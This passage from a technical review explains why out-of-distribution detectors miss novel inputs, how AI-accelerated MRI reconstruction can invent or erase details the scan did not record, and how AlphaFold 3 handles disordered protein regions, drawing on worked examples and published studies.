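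The engineer can use this to tell whether the features are unusual, but not whether the object is new. The dogs in the first experiment, for example, were new but had ordinary features.

A better formula would not solve this, because if a dog and a cat produce the same features, they also get the same logits, the same MSP and the same value for any other score calculated from those features. This is the argument from feature blindness, which holds that a model cannot be uncertain about a property that its features do not register. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* calls the underlying condition feature collapse, in which a model gives a novel input the same representation as a known one.

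*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) illustrates the argument with two input numbers, x1 and x2. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and apart from some noise, the label depends only on whether x1 is positive. A network can therefore ignore x2 without losing accuracy. The input (1, 50) lies fifty standard deviations from the centre of the data, but a network that computes only x1 gives it the same features as (1, 0), an ordinary input.

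Engineers can force a network to respond to every change in its input, but according to the paper, this can make accurate classification harder because many changes, such as dimmer light in a photo of a cat, are irrelevant to the label. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz see an advantage in building the detector from scratch, because training a classifier removes information that classification does not require but a detector might need.

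### What larger networks register

A network with three classes is an extreme case, and one that has to separate a thousand, including many breeds of dog, has to pick up far more detail. To find out how much, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar pictures: textures, plant and animal species, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the thousand classes. They then trained a simple classifier, which they called an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures using the networks' features. The oracle learned from examples of the unfamiliar pictures it had to detect, an advantage no real detector has.

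Even the oracle could not clearly separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary between the two groups, and a more flexible one might have done better. But the oracle's error suggests that much of the necessary information was missing from the features or hard to extract.

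They also found that the Mahalanobis distance made poor use of the available information. In a second experiment, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best, and the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

A small calculation shows why leaving out features can help. Suppose a network has 768 independent features, each following a bell curve. An ordinary picture's squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, is about 768, give or take 39. If a new object shifts one feature by five standard deviations, it adds about 25, less than the normal variation between familiar pictures. With only 32 features, including the one that shifted, the ordinary value is about 32, give or take 8, so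 an extra 25 is about three times the normal variation.

The 32 directions are hard to choose. Li and colleagues needed the unfamiliar pictures to choose them, and the choice did not carry over from one collection to another. In one network, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detection of textures and species significantly worse.

### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

Ensembles and Bayesian methods are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but what they measure is their members' disagreement about which known label is right. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though the world contains as many unfamiliar objects as before. To test this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks. Adding training data reduced its uncertainty and made it worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

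The argument depends on the assumption that enough data will determine every weight that matters. That assumption was false for the two water gauges, but even there the ensemble's members disagreed too little to reveal the error.

Another approach, outlier exposure, shows the network some unfamiliar pictures during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. The training loss has two parts:

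loss = (error on labelled pictures) + α · (distance from equal probabilities on outliers)

With ten classes, the network should give each class 10% on an outlier, and α determines how much this counts. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with outliers from another photograph collection. The network became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar picture, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Having learned to be unsure about a wide range of pictures, it also became less accurate on some that it should have been able to label. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures of known classes that came from other sources or had noise added.

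Adding an "other" class has a similar limitation. When the researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", it put bottles and cans in "other" but did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Larger models trained on more varied data helped. When judged by MSP, ResNet-50, a standard network, let through 77% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, while DINOv2, a much larger model trained on pictures from across the internet, let through 56%. With the largest logit in place of the MSP, the figures were 80% and 45%. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes is useful, but even with DINOv2 the oracle's error was above 5%. Some of the improvement in large models may also come from training data that includes the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Models that had already trained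 on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn were much better at detecting its pictures.

Li and colleagues argue that an improbable picture is not the same as an unfamiliar one. They therefore object to replacing the classifier with a model of the pictures themselves and flagging any picture to which it assigns a low probability. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs, of 1,000 equally common breeds, and half show cats, of 10 equally common breeds. Each dog breed then makes up one picture in 2,000 and each cat breed one in 20. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would rate every dog as 100 times less probable than every cat, although both are familiar. In their tests, a modern image generator did very badly at flagging textures as unfamiliar. It had never trained on textures, but could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions.

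### Confidence that grows with distance

The dogs went undetected because their features were close to those of cats. A detector that uses softmax can also miss inputs very far from the training data, because a classifier's confidence may keep rising with distance.

In a ReLU classifier, it is the logits that continue in a straight line far outside the training data. Suppose there are two classes, and at distance a in some direction the logits are 2a and a. The probability of the first class is:

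exp(2a) / (exp(2a) + exp(a)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

At a = 1 this is 73%, and at a = 10 it is 99.995%. The gap between the two logits has grown from 1 to 10, and softmax converts a larger gap into higher confidence, even though the larger distance provides no more evidence.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these networks are highly confident almost everywhere far from the data. Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits*, studied the case where a single input number, a, grows without limit. If every logit rises or falls at a different rate, the confidence in one class approaches 100%. If the two fastest-rising logits rise at the same rate, the gap between them stays fixed and the confidence may settle at a lower value. For example, logits of 2a + 1 and 2a give 73% however large a becomes.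 In both cases, the uncertainty levels off as the input moves farther away, and Ulmer and Cinà proved that ensembles and several other uncertainty measures have the same problem.

Hein and colleagues addressed this fault by training networks to give low confidence far from the training data, with little effect on accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability is certain to dominate far from the data. Feature distance does not have this fault, because it grows as the features do. But none of these methods would help with the dogs, which are close to the training data in feature space.

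For photographs, the problem may also be less serious than the proof suggests. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that a pixel has a maximum brightness, so a picture can't be scaled up without limit. They also found that unfamiliar pictures tend to produce weaker features, in less familiar combinations, which usually lowers confidence. Kang and colleagues observed the same weakening. In earlier tests by various researchers, softmax confidence detected unfamiliar pictures with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99, which would be impossible if confidence always rose outside the training data.

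Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributes to failure. They trained a network on one of five image collections, such as handwritten digits or house numbers, and tested whether it could recognise pictures from the other four as unfamiliar. The larger loss, an average of 7.4 points of AUROC, occurred because familiar and unfamiliar pictures had overlapping features. The network lost an average of 4.2 points because softmax was too confident about unfamiliar pictures or legitimately unsure about familiar ones.

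Networks that had first trained on ImageNet lost almost nothing to either cause. However, they were tested on separating subjects as different as satellite images, flowers and diseased bean leaves, which is much easier than picking out a dog among cats. The researchers caution that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

### Making feature distance work

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports much better results with feature distance. Ray trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers, random noise and 50 other classes of object. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.679, while Ray's refined version reached 0.948. It combines features from an early and a late layer, scales each list of features to the same length, and passes the distance, with two other measures, to a small network that has learned to recognise unfamiliar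 pictures.

That last step made two of the three tests easier, because the small network had trained on different pictures of the same kinds, house numbers and noise. But this explains little of the gain, since a version trained only on noise still averaged 0.938 and scored 0.922 on the house numbers. A more important limitation is that Ray removed from the test any class that resembled one in CIFAR-10, such as bears and foxes. The refined method scored 0.908 on the remaining objects, so it can detect a flower or a household item, but the experiment does not show whether it can detect a new animal that looks like a familiar one.

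Ray's results also help separate two causes of poor detection, feature blindness and a failure to use information the features contain. Plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.575 on the new classes of object, while distance to the nearest training pictures scored 0.849 with the same network's features. The features therefore contained information that the plain Mahalanobis formula failed to use. Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they selected the best directions.

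Ray also argues that packing each class into a tighter cluster harms detection, since a training method that does so lowered the average from 0.948 to 0.937. The evidence is thin because the comparison used one training run of each version, and when Ray repeated one of them five times, its results varied by nearly as much as the difference between the two versions.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found useful information in parts of a network that standard detectors neglect. Their network had 768 features. For any given picture, a small change to the features raises the MSP fastest in one direction and leaves it almost unchanged in the 767 directions at right angles to that one. Their method discards the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures how far the picture's features lie from those of correctly labelled pictures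 of the predicted class, then combines this distance with the MSP.

The combination matched or beat the MSP alone in 382 of 385 tests, though the gains could be very small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points on two versions of the same network. Shin and Kim were predicting which labels would be wrong, which is a different task from detecting new classes. For detecting new classes, *MaRS* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis score on residual features beat a strong recent variant in almost all its comparisons. *TrustMix* (2026) found that averaging the distance over several layers gave a better signal than the last layer alone. This fits the blindness argument, since earlier layers may keep details that the last layer has dropped.

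It is still unclear how far an engineer can get without examples of the unfamiliar data. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that a rule for rescaling features, chosen using only familiar data, could come close to the best rescaling chosen using unfamiliar data. But this rule sets a single number, whereas Li and colleagues had to choose among hundreds of directions for their oracle, and their choice depended on what they wanted to detect.

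### Red ink and black ink

Even an obvious difference can be hard to detect if it affects the wrong features. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using only photographs without ink marks. They then tested whether detectors could flag photographs that had ink marks. For one detector, Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red ink looks more like a lesion.

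The paper's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice somebody in a gorilla suit. To rule out other differences between the photographs as the cause, the researchers digitally recoloured another kind of foreign object, the colour charts that appear beside some lesions. Across 40 detectors and seven sets of tests, most detectors did significantly worse when the foreign object did not resemble what the network had learned to look at. Performance dropped more for detectors that used feature distance than for those that used confidence.

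Changes in the ink's colour did shift the network's features, but mainly in directions in which the training features already varied widely, and Mahalanobis distance discounts those directions. In the earlier example with two features, a shift of 2 counted for 16 in one direction and only 1 in the other. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar objects for several detectors, but Anthony and colleagues could do this only because they knew that colour was the problem.

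### Deepfakes from a new source

In a study of manipulated videos, feature distance declined less than other scores on new data, but it was weak even on the original data. Sharma, Ghasemigol and Motai (2026), in *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection*, trained eleven kinds of network to tell real faces from fake ones in the FaceForensics++ collection, then tested them on two other collections, CelebDF and DFDC. The correct label was still either "real" or "fake", so the networks met new kinds of example but no new classes.

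For each network, the researchers calculated five uncertainty scores and measured how well each one tracked the network's errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score tracked them perfectly, 0 that it had no linear relationship with them, and a negative value that the network tended to be more certain when it was wrong. The averages were:

| Uncertainty score | FaceForensics++ | CelebDF | DFDC |
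|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal score | 0.405 | 0.083 | −0.040 |
| Estimated aleatoric uncertainty | 0.329 | 0.051 | −0.015 |
| Softmax confidence after calibration | 0.301 | 0.047 | −0.015 |
| Spread of predictions under dropout | 0.240 | 0.051 | −0.005 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.086 | 0.155 | 0.011 |

The first four scores, all derived from the network's predictions, lost on average more than 90% of their correlation with the errors across the two new collections. Sharma and colleagues report an average loss of only 2.9% for feature distance and call it the only signal that stayed stable, but its correlation rose on CelebDF and fell almost to zero on DFDC. Even the CelebDF correlation of 0.155 would account for only about 2% of the variation in errors.

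The researchers also combined the five scores, weighting them so that the combined score tracked errors on FaceForensics++ as closely as possible. For seven of the eleven networks, the combined score correlated negatively with errors on at least one new collection. On DFDC, every network labelled every video as fake, and feature distance gave almost no indication of which were real.

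## Medical image reconstruction that adds details the scan did not record

Fast medical scans skip many measurements, so they may not record the information needed to tell a healthy patient from a sick one. Software fills the gap using patterns it learned from other people's scans, and can add a detail that the patient does not have or remove one that the patient does. This differs from classifying a photograph of a dog, which contains the information needed to tell the dog from a cat even if the classifier's features miss it.

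This problem matters most for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which is slow. A faster scan collects signal for a shorter time, so its images are noisier or less sharp (Haller, 2025, *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*). Engineers have compensated with mathematical methods for years, and AI tools for the same purpose have recently spread through hospitals.

### What a scan leaves open

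Researchers describe a scan with the equation

y = Ax + e

where x is the list of pixel values in the true image, A is a matrix that describes how the scanner works, e is noise and y is the list of measurements. Working back from y to x is called an inverse problem. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, many different images produce the same measurements. The null space of A, also called its kernel, is the set of all images n for which An = 0. Adding any of them to x changes the image but not the measurements, since A(x + n) = Ax.

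Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner records only their sum. The images (2, 2) and (3, 1) both give a reading of 4. They differ by (1, −1), which is in the null space because its entries sum to zero. The reading alone therefore cannot determine which image produced it. A method that always returns (3, 1) for this reading is correct for patients whose true image is (3, 1), but adds a false bright spot to the image of every patient whose true image is (2, 2).

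The two images are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so any single answer must be at least half that distance, about 0.71, from one of them. Their average, (2.5, 1.5), is exactly half that distance from both, so no method can do better in the worst case. However, the average is a blurred image that matches neither patient.

An MRI scanner measures how strongly each of many striped wave patterns, from broad to fine, is present in the slice. A full set of these measurements determines the image. An accelerated scan usually records the broadest patterns and skips many of the others, so its null space consists of images made entirely from the skipped patterns. A large, smooth object affects the measurements because it contains broad patterns, while a small or thin one may barely affect them.

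### Why accuracy on one image can cause errors on another

The theorems in *The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025) show what the null space implies for every reconstruction method, whether or not it uses a neural network. Several resemble the no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms.

One theorem shows that accuracy on one image can force errors on another. Let x be a patient's true image, and let x′ = x + d be the same image with an extra detail d from the null space. The two scans are identical, so the method returns the same picture for both. If that picture is within a distance δ of x′, it must be at least ‖d‖ − δ from x, where ‖d‖ is the size of the detail. In the two-pixel example, a method with an error of only 0.1 on (3, 1) has an error of at least 1.31 on (2, 2). The theorem also covers details that the scanner registers so faintly that noise could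 hide them.

Gottschling and colleagues warn that standard training may encourage this. For example, suppose training minimises the average squared error, and 90% of the training images are (2, 2) and 10% are (3, 1), both of which give a reading of 4. The best reconstruction from that reading is then the weighted average, (2.1, 1.9), which has an error of 0.14 on the common image and 1.27 on the rare one. If only one training image in a thousand were (3, 1), the best reconstruction would be (2.001, 1.999), and the rare finding would almost disappear from it. The average error would be low in both cases, so a developer who checked only that could miss the problem.

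They also show that hallucinations, where they occur, are not rare. Suppose a method correctly recovers a detail in 95% of noisy scans of patients who have it. If the detail is in the null space, noisy scans of patients without it have the same distribution, so the method will add the detail to 95% of those as well. The result changes little if the scan barely records the detail. If the noise is bell-shaped and the detail shifts the measurements by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the two distributions overlap by 96%, and the method will add the false detail to at least 91% of scans of patients without it.

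A method could avoid this problem by using very faint differences in the measurements, but it would then become unstable. Suppose the two-pixel scanner also records one hundredth of the difference between the pixels. It gives (4, 0) for the image (2, 2) and (4, 0.02) for (3, 1), so a method can recover both images exactly. To do so, it must turn a difference of 0.02 in the measurements into a difference of 1.41 in the image, which is 71 times as large. Noise of 0.02 in the second reading would be enough to create the bright spot or erase it.

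More generally, if a method has an error of at most δ on both x and x′, it must multiply the difference between their measurements by at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2δ) / ‖A(x − x′)‖

With an error of 0.5 on each image, the factor falls from 71 to about 21. With an error of 0.71, it falls to zero, because the method can return the blurred average for both images. Gottschling and colleagues call this the accuracy-stability trade-off. They show that the best balance is generally difficult to find, and that an optimal method may be impossible to construct for some problems.

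These errors also occur in practice. Gottschling and colleagues collected examples from several imaging tasks in which AI methods produced realistic features that were absent from the true images. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues report in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) that hallucinations appeared even among the top entries in fastMRI, a 2020 competition to reconstruct accelerated MRI scans.

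### Older methods and their assumptions

Before deep learning, a common approach was sparse regularisation, which looks for an image that fits the measurements and is simple in a way an engineer has specified, such as having few bright pixels or few edges. Compressed sensing, an older technique for accelerating MRI, works this way.

An example from astronomy shows why reconstruction can succeed with fewer measurements than pixels. Suppose a telescope records the total brightness of three pixels and a second sum that counts the first pixel once, the second twice and the third three times. If the image contains a single star, its position is the second number divided by the first. Readings of 2 and 4 mean a star of brightness 2 in the middle pixel. No two single-star images give the same two readings, so the method is always right about such images.

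Two stars of brightness 1 in the outer pixels would also give readings of 2 and 4. A method that looks for the fewest stars would report one star in the middle, where there is none, and miss both real ones. The null space causes the same error here as in a neural network.

An engineer who uses sparse regularisation writes down the assumption behind it, so others can judge whether it suits the images at hand. A network learns its assumptions from training images, and they are spread over its weights, where nobody can read them directly. The learned assumptions may also be more accurate, because real anatomy has far more structure than "few edges" can describe. This is why networks can reconstruct a good image from fewer measurements, and why a false detail from a network tends to look like anatomy.

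### When a detail transfers

*The Troublesome Kernel* gives sufficient conditions for a hallucination. Iagaru and colleagues found necessary and sufficient conditions for a type of error they call detail transfer. They begin with a set of realistic images and a limit, ε, on the size of the noise. They call a method consistent if applying the scanner's equation to its reconstruction reproduces the measurements to within ε.

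A method transfers a detail d of size η to an image x if it meets these requirements over some range of noise:

- The image with the false detail, x + d, is itself realistic.
- The reconstructions from scans of x are within η of x + d and at least η away from x.
- At least one of them is exactly x + d.

(The "size" η is therefore a threshold for the error, which can be smaller than the detail itself.)

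If a consistent method produces realistic outputs and η is at most half the size of the detail, then by the main theorem the method transfers d to x if and only if it is accurate enough on x + d, meaning that it returns x + d exactly from at least one noisy scan of x + d and stays within η of it over the corresponding range of noise. A scan of x with noise e contains the same numbers as a scan of x + d with noise e − Ad, so the same output that recovers the detail in a patient who has it invents the detail in a patient who does not.

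This makes hallucinations easier to test for, because a developer can do so without knowing the true image behind a suspicious scan. The developer only needs to test the method on a known image that contains the detail, and check that the same image without the detail would also be realistic and would give nearly the same measurements.

The theory also implies that a consistent method with realistic outputs can't transfer a detail larger than the diameter of the scan's feasible set. The feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced the scan, given the noise limit, and its diameter is the largest distance between any two of those images. If (2, 2) and (3, 1) are the only realistic images with a sum of 4, the diameter is 1.41. If any pair of non-negative numbers is realistic, the feasible set runs from (4, 0) to (0, 4) and its diameter is 5.66.

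Methods that most people would consider well behaved cannot avoid smaller transfers. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method with realistic outputs will transfer some detail of any size η below half the diameter if it meets either of two conditions. It may be consistent and produce reconstructions from a given scan that all lie within η of each other, as they do for any method that returns a single image. Or it may be so stable that noise never moves its output by more than η. Adding noise during training, a common way to make networks stable, therefore does not protect against hallucination, and a difference small enough to be noise may also be a real finding.

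In the two-pixel example, a method could get around the theorem in two ways. It could return (2.5, 1.5), which neither invents nor erases the full bright spot but is not a realistic image. Or it could return both (2, 2) and (3, 1), showing the radiologist that the scan fits either. Most commercial interest is in methods that return a single sharp image, and the theorem applies to those.

### Tests on digits and brain scans

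Iagaru and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits. They shrank images of 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained networks to restore them, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly and with no hallucinations, including the digits it had never trained on. No two digits in the collection had the same small version, so each small image was enough to determine the original.

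But the most similar small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, and the researchers also trained networks with noise of 0.3 and 0.6. Both hallucinated, the one with more noise more often and more severely. It turned one 4 into a clear 9. The researchers then made a small version of that 9 and added noise to it 50 times, and each time the network's output was closer to the 9 than to the original 4. The training set had no 4s, which may have made the network more likely to guess a 9, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained without noise could restore 4s. Its learned features worked on new digits as long as the measurements contained enough information to determine the image.

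For MRI, the researchers used more than 16,500 brain slices from the fastMRI collection, each 320 by 320 pixels, and simulated a scan eight times faster than normal. A U-Net, a standard type of network for images, reconstructed the slices. The researchers wanted to find pairs of different brains in the collection with nearly the same measurements, but even the closest pairs had measurements that differed by more than noise could explain.

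They therefore made pairs by hand. They cut a detail from one patient's scan, removed the part of it that the accelerated scanner would record, and blended the rest into another patient's scan. If the result still looked realistic, the accelerated scan could not show whether the detail was there. This worked for blood vessels (both added and removed), the fluid-filled ventricle at the centre of the brain, and a cyst of the pineal gland. The U-Net's reconstructions showed none of these changes, so the network would have erased the cyst if the scan had been a real patient's.

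The result was different for a larger mass. Much of it consisted of patterns that the scanner recorded, so removing the recorded part greatly changed its appearance. A consistent method could not have invented the original mass from a scan of a healthy brain. It was unclear whether the altered version still looked realistic.

In another test, the researchers used an image with a pasted detail as the true image and added slight noise to its measurements ten times. The U-Net missed the detail each time. Its outputs differed from its first reconstruction by at most about 1% of the size of the missing detail, so repeating the reconstruction with fresh noise would have made the result look very stable.

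The researchers also replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 pairs of original and altered images, after removing pairs whose measurements or reconstructions differed too much or whose reconstructions were inconsistent. According to the theory, a method's error on at least one image in each pair must be at least half the distance between the two images. The larger of the U-Net's two errors was usually above this minimum but of the same order of magnitude. Its output typically matched neither ventricle. The experiment shows which details an accelerated scan cannot rule out, but because the patients are artificial, it does not show how often real patients have such details.

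### Accelerated MRI in the clinic

In *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, Hakim, Rohner and colleagues (2026) compared standard scans of real patients with accelerated scans reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial AI tool. They compared the scans by sequence, a set of images taken with one group of scanner settings. According to the results that Iagaru and colleagues quote, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, and 95.7% were as good as the standard ones or better. Yet 84.8% contained new artefacts, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Important regions such as the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined.

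In two of the patients, the accelerated images had slightly better overall quality and less noise than the standard ones, but they also showed new marks in the temporal lobes that a radiologist could have mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed there were no lesions there.

Iagaru and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The study shows that new artefacts are common with this tool, but 84.8% is not a hallucination rate, because an artefact is any feature of an image that does not come from the body, including ripples and streaks that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy. The false marks in two patients show that some artefacts were more deceptive than that, but not how many.

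Other studies of accelerated MRI have been more favourable. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) compared 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, using software from the same Deep Resolve family. Four neuroradiologists rated image quality on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced each image. In *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI*, 166 patients had both a conventional scan and a faster one with AI reconstruction. Three readers gave the AI images better scores for overall quality and found fewer artefacts in them.

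These results are compatible with those of Hakim and colleagues. The abdominal study examined a different part of the body with a different type of scan, and faster scanning removes some artefacts by giving patients less time to move. More importantly, a rating of image quality doesn't measure whether each detail is real. A false lesion with sharp edges would not lower the score, and overall image quality had gone up for the two patients with false marks.

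### Two ways to warn a radiologist

A reference scan would expose such errors, but hospitals use accelerated scans because they want to avoid the longer ones. Researchers have therefore looked for warnings that need only the accelerated scan. (The protein models in the next section produce a confidence score that they learn in training.)

One approach uses a generative model, such as a diffusion model, to produce many reconstructions that all fit the scan. The software marks pixels as uncertain where these samples differ. Suppose again that 90% of training images with a sum of 4 are (2, 2) and the rest are (3, 1). A model that has learned these frequencies returns (2, 2) in about 90% of samples and (3, 1) in the rest. The radiologist can then see from the samples that the first pixel is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that 2 is its more likely value.

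But if the training set contained no image like (3, 1), every sample would be (2, 2) and the standard deviation would be zero, even though the scan would be just as ambiguous as before. Iagaru and colleagues point out that variance among samples is reliable only if the model stays within the true range of images, which nobody can yet guarantee. They also note that the model may present hallucinations as features with high confidence. Samples can also differ and all be wrong. In some of their tests with a diffusion model that sharpens satellite images, the samples showed different details, none of which matched the original.

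The alternative is to compute the diameter of the feasible set, which does not depend on the reconstruction model. Iagaru and colleagues do this with a collection of reference images. Their algorithm calculates what the scanner would have recorded for each image, keeps the images whose calculated recordings match the patient's scan to within the noise, and finds the two that are furthest apart. No reconstruction method can have a worst-case error smaller than half the distance between them. A radiologist can also judge whether the difference between the two images matters medically.

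For the reading 4, the algorithm would report a diameter of 1.41 even if the collection contained only one example of (3, 1) and a million of (2, 2). This makes it better at revealing rare possibilities, but the diameter doesn't measure how likely they are. A radiologist alerted to every physically possible cyst might soon ignore the alarms.

Iagaru and colleagues prove that the algorithm's estimate never exceeds the true diameter and approaches it as the collection of reference images grows. If only one reference image matches the scan, the estimate is zero, which can mean either that the scan determines the image or that the collection is too small. If none matches, the method gives no estimate. The automatic search was useless for brain scans because more than 16,500 slices contained no suitable pair.

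The search did work for satellite images, which the researchers cut into more than 160,000 small patches. On these patches the diffusion model's errors were close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that its outputs were near the middle of the feasible set and lacked sharp detail. A similar approach might work for medical images, but the search treats each patch independently of its neighbours. One satellite result had farmland in the middle of a forest, which is possible but unlikely, and a brain assembled this way could be much less plausible.

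For now, the manual pasting method is the more practical option for MRI. A radiologist who suspects the software has missed a cyst can paste one into the reconstruction, remove the part the scanner would have recorded, and see whether the result still looks like a cyst. If it does, the scan can't rule the cyst out. If it no longer looks realistic, the radiologist can trust the reconstruction on that point. The method requires a known linear model of the scanner, and it only tests for features that someone thinks to check.

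### What agreement with the scan can fix

Many developers build the scanner's equation into the software so that the reconstruction has to agree with the measurements. Suppose a network proposes (3, 2) for a scan with a reading of 4. The proposed pixels add up to 5, so a correction step subtracts 0.5 from each and returns (2.5, 1.5). For a general scanner without noise, the corrected image is

z + A⁺(y − Az)

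where z is the network's proposal and A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts the mismatch in the measurements into the smallest change to the image that removes it.

A consistent method, whose images must match the scan to within the noise limit ε, cannot add arbitrary details. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it can transfer a detail only if the measurements with and without that detail differ by no more than 2ε, because both images must be within ε of the same scan. A network without such a check could add a large mass that the measurements contradict, but the correction step would remove the mass or change it beyond recognition. In the satellite tests, the researchers tried to remove a group of houses using only changes that would not show up in the measurements. They only managed to blur the houses, so an analyst could trust that something like them was there.

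The correction step does not change the part of the image that lies in the null space. If the network outputs (3, 1) and the patient's true image is (2, 2), the sum is already 4, so the step corrects nothing. It also would not restore the pasted cyst, because the U-Net's reconstructions agreed with the measurements without it. A radiologist may find an invented detail more persuasive because the image agrees with the scan, even though the scan contains no information about that detail.

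Reducing these errors while keeping the images sharp requires a smaller feasible set, which a better network cannot provide. The scanner has to record more data or record it with less noise, or somebody has to know enough about the patient to exclude some of the candidates. If the two-pixel scanner also recorded the first pixel clearly, a reading of 2 or 3 would show which candidate was correct. The high-resolution 3D images resolved the same kind of ambiguity for the two patients with false marks in their temporal lobes, but they required the extra scanning time that acceleration is meant to save.

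## Protein structure prediction where the protein has no fixed structure

Some proteins have no single true structure to predict. A protein is a chain of smaller units called residues. Many chains fold into one stable shape, but others keep moving between many shapes, either along their whole length or in stretches called intrinsically disordered regions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* cites an estimate that 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered. Software that returns one position for every atom cannot describe such a region correctly, so its users need a warning that the positions there mean little.

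### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules fit together. The user supplies the sequence of residues and the chemical structure of any small molecule, and the model returns coordinates for every atom. The software looks up similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment. Residues that tend to change together over evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.

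Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, report that the model beat specialised tools in all but one category of molecule. They trained it mainly on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Most of these experiments require molecules that hold still. Where part of a protein moves too much, the archive has no coordinates for it, and one large complex in the paper has 1,854 residues missing in this way. The training data therefore consists mostly of proteins, and parts of proteins, with a stable shape.

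AlphaFold 3 produces its structures by diffusion. During training, the network learned to predict the original positions of atoms in known structures after random noise had shifted them. It learned local details, such as the angles between bonds, from small shifts and the overall shape from large ones. To make a prediction, the model starts from random positions and removes the noise in steps. Each run gives one sharply defined structure, even where the network is uncertain.

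In a disordered region, a diffusion-based model may produce a neat but false helix with realistic bonds, because nearly all the regions it learned from had similar structure. The older AlphaFold 2, which does not use diffusion, usually drew these regions as long, loose ribbons that biologists had learned to recognise.

Abramson and colleagues call hallucination the biggest issue with the generative approach. Their main remedy was to add structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2, to the training data. Disordered regions usually appear in these structures as extended loops, which AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate. Abramson and colleagues report that this greatly reduced hallucination. The software's ranking of candidate structures also favours those with more surface exposed to the surrounding water.

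However, the loops are a convention and, like the helices, were not measured. *The Disordome Paradigm* argues that a single extended loop still misrepresents a region that moves through a broad range of shapes. AlphaFold 2 was also an imperfect source of examples. *Fold or flop* examined its predictions for 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disorder and no known structure. In some groups of proteins, AlphaFold 2 gave up to 80% of the disordered residues a false structure, mostly in long helices.

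### A confidence score learned in training

AlphaFold 3 gives each atom a score called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The test itself, LDDT, compares a prediction with the true structure. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains that LDDT uses all pairs of atoms within 15 ångströms of each other in the true structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It averages the shares of those distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. For example, if an atom has ten neighbours and the prediction gets 4, 6, 9 and 10 of the distances right at these tolerances, the LDDT is (40 + 60 + 90 + 100)/4, or 72.5 out of 100.

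For a new protein nobody knows the true distances, so the model estimates its prediction's LDDT. Users generally treat a pLDDT above 70 as confident and one below 50 as very low. A second score, the predicted aligned error, estimates for each pair of residues how far out of place one would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the other. Two rigid parts joined by a flexible link may each have a high pLDDT, but a large aligned error between them means their predicted relative position is unreliable.

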